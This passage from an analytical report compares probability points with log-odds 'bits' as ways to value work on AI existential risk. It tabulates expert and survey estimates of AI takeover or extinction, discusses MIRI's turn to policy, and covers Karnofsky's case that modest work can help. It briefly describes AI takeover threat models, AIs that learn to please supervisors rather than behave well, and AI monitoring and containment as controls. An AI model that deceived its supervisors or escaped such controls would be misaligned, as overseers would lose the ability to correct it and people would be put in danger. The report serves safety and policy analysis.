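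If Grace were certain she was in the doomed world, doubling the chance of survival would save an expected 0.0000000000002 lives, approximately, among the eight billion people alive now. The future would have to contain 38 sextillion lives for the doubling to be worth as much as saving one child from malaria. Unless she gives that much weight to future people, she should buy the bednets. Measured in bits, this doubling is as large as any other, but to compare it with bednets she has to say how many lives a bit is worth. At even odds, one bit would save an expected 1.3 billion people. If she paid the same price for every bit, she would pay as much to save a tiny fraction of one life in the doomed world as to save those 1.3 billion people.

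## Current risk estimates and what the choice of measure changes

Most published estimates put humanity's chance of survival between 10% and 90%, far above Soares's 2^−75. In that range, the choice between probability points and bits makes little difference. A small gain in log odds adds probability in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of survival, so the same gain adds only about 2.8 times as many points at 50% as at 10% or 90%, the two extremes of the range.

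| Survival probability | Points gained from a hundredth of a bit | Times smaller than at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.17 | 1 |
| 25% or 75% | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.062 | 2.8 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.033 | 5.3 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.0069 | 25 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.0007 | 250 |

The choice matters as much to extreme optimists as to extreme pessimists. (Whole bits vary slightly more. Between 10% and 90%, a bit is worth up to 3.6 times as many points in one place as in another.)

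Suppose a funder gives equal credence to a world at 50% and a world at 90%, and each of two small projects would help in only one of them. Points and bits rank the projects differently only if the project for the 90% world adds between 1 and 2.8 times as many bits as the other. Few funders can estimate a project's effect that precisely. NunoSempere's range for the price of a basis point spanned a factor of about 700. If the second world is at 0.1% instead of 90%, the measures disagree whenever the project there adds between 1 and 250 times as many bits, which covers a lot of realistic comparisons.

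### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and Hubinger publicly backed him. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans: ">10% within the next decade". This is a lower bound, and it excludes extinction after that decade and futures in which people survive under permanent AI control. So his probability that humanity survives and keeps control must be below 90%. One bit is worth 4.7 percentage points at 90%, and more at Hubinger's probability, unless that is below about 5%.

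The definition of failure can matter more than the choice of expert. In 2026 Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Greenblatt that only about a quarter of takeovers would lead to extinction, which would make the risk of extinction about 9%. On these estimates, one bit adds 13.8 percentage points to the chance of survival if survival means avoiding a takeover, and 4.2 if it only means avoiding extinction.

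Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists some better-known estimates. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", an outcome that might include some futures counted as survival in this report.

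Others are more worried. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time span given. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams thinks such measures are likely and would work, his overall estimate could be much lower.

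Christiano gave no numerical estimate. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Axios also quotes him as expecting humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. This implies that survival is unlikely in that scenario, but we can't place his estimate on the curve without knowing how likely he thinks the scenario is.

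Yudkowsky and Soares are hard to place for the same reason. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for the claim in its title, and they think the outcome is about as certain as a human losing at chess to the best program. Their near-certainty is conditional on somebody building superintelligence. If they put survival in that case at 1%, one bit of progress on the odds adds 1.0 points to it, and if they put it at 0.1%, one bit adds 0.1. Their overall survival probability also includes the chance that governments stop anyone from building superintelligence.

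One critical review of the book estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. The reviewer, by this field's standards "a rosy optimist", listed five things that could prevent it:

- Nobody builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70%).
- Better methods solve alignment even if ordinary training doesn't (70%).
- People shut dangerous systems down after a near miss (60%).
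- AI turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone (20%).

Each figure assumes that the other safeguards have failed, so the chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. At that level of risk, one bit is worth 1.3 points, only slightly more than at a 1% chance of survival. The reviewer also estimated a chance of about 8% that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way. Including this risk lowers the chance of survival to about 89% and raises the value of one bit to 5.0 points.

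The result depends heavily on the five guesses. As the reviewer pointed out, the risk would be only 59% even if each safeguard had a 90% chance of failing. But one bit would then be worth 17.2 points, 13 times as much as under the reviewer's own figures.

The estimate depends even more on which probabilities one multiplies. The reviewer lists things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, while pessimists tend to list things that must all go right to avoid one. Two people could therefore answer 70% to every question and reach opposite conclusions. If there are five independent safeguards, any one of which is enough, and each has a 70% chance of working, the risk of failure is 0.2%. If there are five independent requirements, all of them necessary, and each has a 70% chance of being met, the chance of survival is 17%.

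### What surveys find

AI researchers as a group give lower figures than most people quoted in the news. In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". With no time limit, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

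Worried researchers may have been more likely to take part, but the organisers' *FAQ* on their methods gives good reasons to think that this didn't produce the 5%. The invitation didn't mention risk, about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and people who had hardly thought about the subject had the same median answer as everyone else. The organisers still don't consider the answers reliable forecasts and recommend treating them as rough estimates.

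Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But people still rely on the 2023 figures for the size of the risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the same question and used the 2023 figures as its benchmark for researchers.

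Half of the researchers gave 5% or less, so the mean of 16.2% comes from a minority who gave much higher estimates. One bit is worth 2.4 points at the median and 7.4 at the mean. A funder who trusted every respondent equally would have a pooled risk of 16.2%, but a project that every respondent thought would add one bit would be worth less than 7.4 points to her. This is because, as in Ben's case, averaging the estimates first makes the outcome look more uncertain than many respondents think it is.

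People who choose to engage with the subject give much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5% before the event. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, so a bit was worth between 2.4 and 17.2 points to each of them. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook, and others named prominent pessimists who could have widened the range.

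| Who and when | Estimated risk | What counts as failure | Value of one bit (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Near certain if anyone builds superintelligence | Everyone dies | 1.0 at 99% risk, 0.1 at 99.9% |
| Williams, September 2026 | 70% within three years, without regulation or a slowdown | Extinction | 16.2 |
| Irving, reported in 2026 | About 50%, no time span | Extinction | 16.7 |
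| Shlegeris, 2026 | About 35% within ten years | AI takeover | 13.8 |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Median 25% before 2100 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 10.7 |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25%, no time span | Things go "really, really badly" | 10.7 |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Above 10% within a decade | Extinction | 4.7 at exactly 10% |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Median 5%, no time span | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 2.4 |
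| Critical reviewer, 2025 | 2.6%, no time span | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | 1.3 |

Each value is calculated as if the stated risk were the whole risk of failure. For everyone in the table except Yudkowsky and Soares, one bit would be worth between 1.3 and 16.7 probability points, and most of that spread is due to the optimists at the bottom.

### Why MIRI moved from research to policy

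Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, has had to make decisions from near the bottom of the curve. It spent most of its history on technical research, including a large push that began in 2017. By the end of 2020, Soares judged that this push had "largely failed". MIRI (2024) announced that it would probably prioritise policy and communication over research. Its main policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later.

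MIRI said it made the change because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hopeful about governments, since policymakers and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, for instance, the majority leader opened by asking attendees for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought its policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to succeed. In a later update that year, MIRI wrote that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and that a catastrophe on the scale of extinction was extremely likely unless governments suspended work on the most advanced AI.

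Comparing plans by their chance of success is natural when counting in probability points, but here it gives the same answer in bits. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a ban that saves everyone, and a 0.5% chance that researchers solve alignment if there is no ban. The overall chance of survival is then 4.5%. MIRI could try to double the odds of either the ban or the alignment solution.

| Odds doubled | Survival probability after | Gain in points | Gain in bits |
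| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Of a ban | 8.2% | 3.7 | 0.92 |
| Of solving alignment without a ban | 5.0% | 0.48 | 0.15 |

The policy plan gains 8 times as much as the alignment plan in probability points and 6 times as much in bits. The two measures rank the plans the same way because both plans start from the same overall probability. It would still be a mistake to conclude that the plans are equally good because each doubles the odds of something. One bit of progress on alignment adds only 0.15 bits to the log odds of survival here, because most of the chance of survival comes from other sources.

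MIRI's growing hope about governments does fit probability points better than log odds. If the chance of a ban rises from 1% to 4%, the next bit of progress towards one (a doubling of its odds) is worth 3.7 points instead of 1.0, considering the ban alone. That increase gives someone who values every bit equally no reason to switch to campaigning. She would need to think that the change in mood had also made campaigning more effective, so that a year of it now adds more bits. That is quite plausible, and MIRI may have had both effects in mind.

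Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, added a dissent to the 2024 statement. She thought MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term was research, and wanted more technical work that could support safety standards and persuade government advisers and AI companies. In the example above, research would be the better choice if MIRI could add more than 3.2 bits to the odds of solving alignment in the time it takes to add one bit to the odds of a ban. Changing the unit doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what MIRI is good at.

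A commenter questioned the pessimism. They guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to develop original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions, and thought this was weak evidence that nobody could solve it within ten years. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed they didn't need it. Someone who replied in MIRI's defence agreed that the premise mattered, and would have been much less keen on government intervention without it.

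People less pessimistic than MIRI can also favour a similar change of emphasis. The summit attendees, whose median risk estimate was 25%, could each name up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy came near the top, while technical safety research came tenth of 14, chosen by 15%. The question was about additional resources, so the low ranking doesn't mean they thought technical research unimportant.

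### Survival without an impressive effort

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied more hopefully to Yudkowsky in his 2023 essay *Success without dignity*. He imagined a future of "minimal dignity", in which the groups working on existential risk from AI stop growing and make no surprising discoveries. Even then, he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10%.

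His argument starts with the first AI systems that are roughly as capable as humans. He thought aligning them could plausibly be easy or extremely hard. Much would depend on how accurately people reward good behaviour, and on whether the systems learn the intended lesson or merely learn to please their supervisors. Fairly simple precautions might help, such as training some AIs to look for dangerous behaviour in others, deliberately trying to provoke failures, or training systems using information about their internal states.

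If that worked, safe systems could soon greatly outnumber dangerous ones. Karnofsky thought they might find an alignment method that still works on more capable AI, make computer systems secure enough to contain even very capable AI, or demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments impose strict controls. He admitted that none of this would guarantee humanity's safety. He argued more broadly that most successful human projects look messy up close, and that a bednet with holes in it can still prevent malaria.

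One part of the case is weaker now. Karnofsky took some comfort in how the best models of the time had been trained, which was mostly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning (training by reward). He guessed that developers would come to reward results on longer tasks, which he expected to make matters worse, and they have since moved a long way in that direction.

If he is right about the odds, modest work is worth much more. Suppose survival requires that the first human-level systems turn out safe and that people handle what follows sensibly. Suppose also that better standards and monitoring would raise the chance of sensible handling from 50% to 60%.

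| Chance that the first systems are safe | Survival before | Survival after | Gain in points | Gain in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 10% | 12% | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.3% | 0.05 | 0.26 |

The improvement is worth nearly the same number of bits to the optimist and the pessimist, but 40 times as many probability points to the optimist. Someone who counts in bits can see value in unglamorous work without Karnofsky's argument, as long as she agrees that the work improves the odds at all.

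Karnofsky thought many people didn't agree even with that. He described an outlook on which humanity is doomed without a miracle, so almost nothing matters except buying time and finding brilliant people with unexpected ideas. He preferred to think that "every little bit" helps, including good relations with regulators and a good public reputation. He suspected that the miracle outlook appeals to some people partly because they would rather do pure research than deal with such things. He also warned that his own approach involves ugly trade-offs, since almost any attempt to help could make things worse.

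The main reply came from Soares in a late 2022 exchange, which Karnofsky summarised in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* and referred to in the essay. Soares thinks there are deep reasons why training an AI to do research that makes a real difference, including alignment research, would be dangerous. If he is right, the plan fails early, because the systems meant to help with the rest of the problem are already a threat.

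Karnofsky could imagine being about 70% confident in Soares's view if he had thought about it much more. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1% if Soares is right and 35% if he is wrong, and some work would add one bit either way. The work adds 5.1 probability points for someone 70% confident in Soares's view and 0.27 for someone 99% confident. Measured in points, modest work looks nearly worthless only to people who are almost sure that Soares is right, and Karnofsky doubted that most people, or even Soares and Yudkowsky, had grounds to be that sure.
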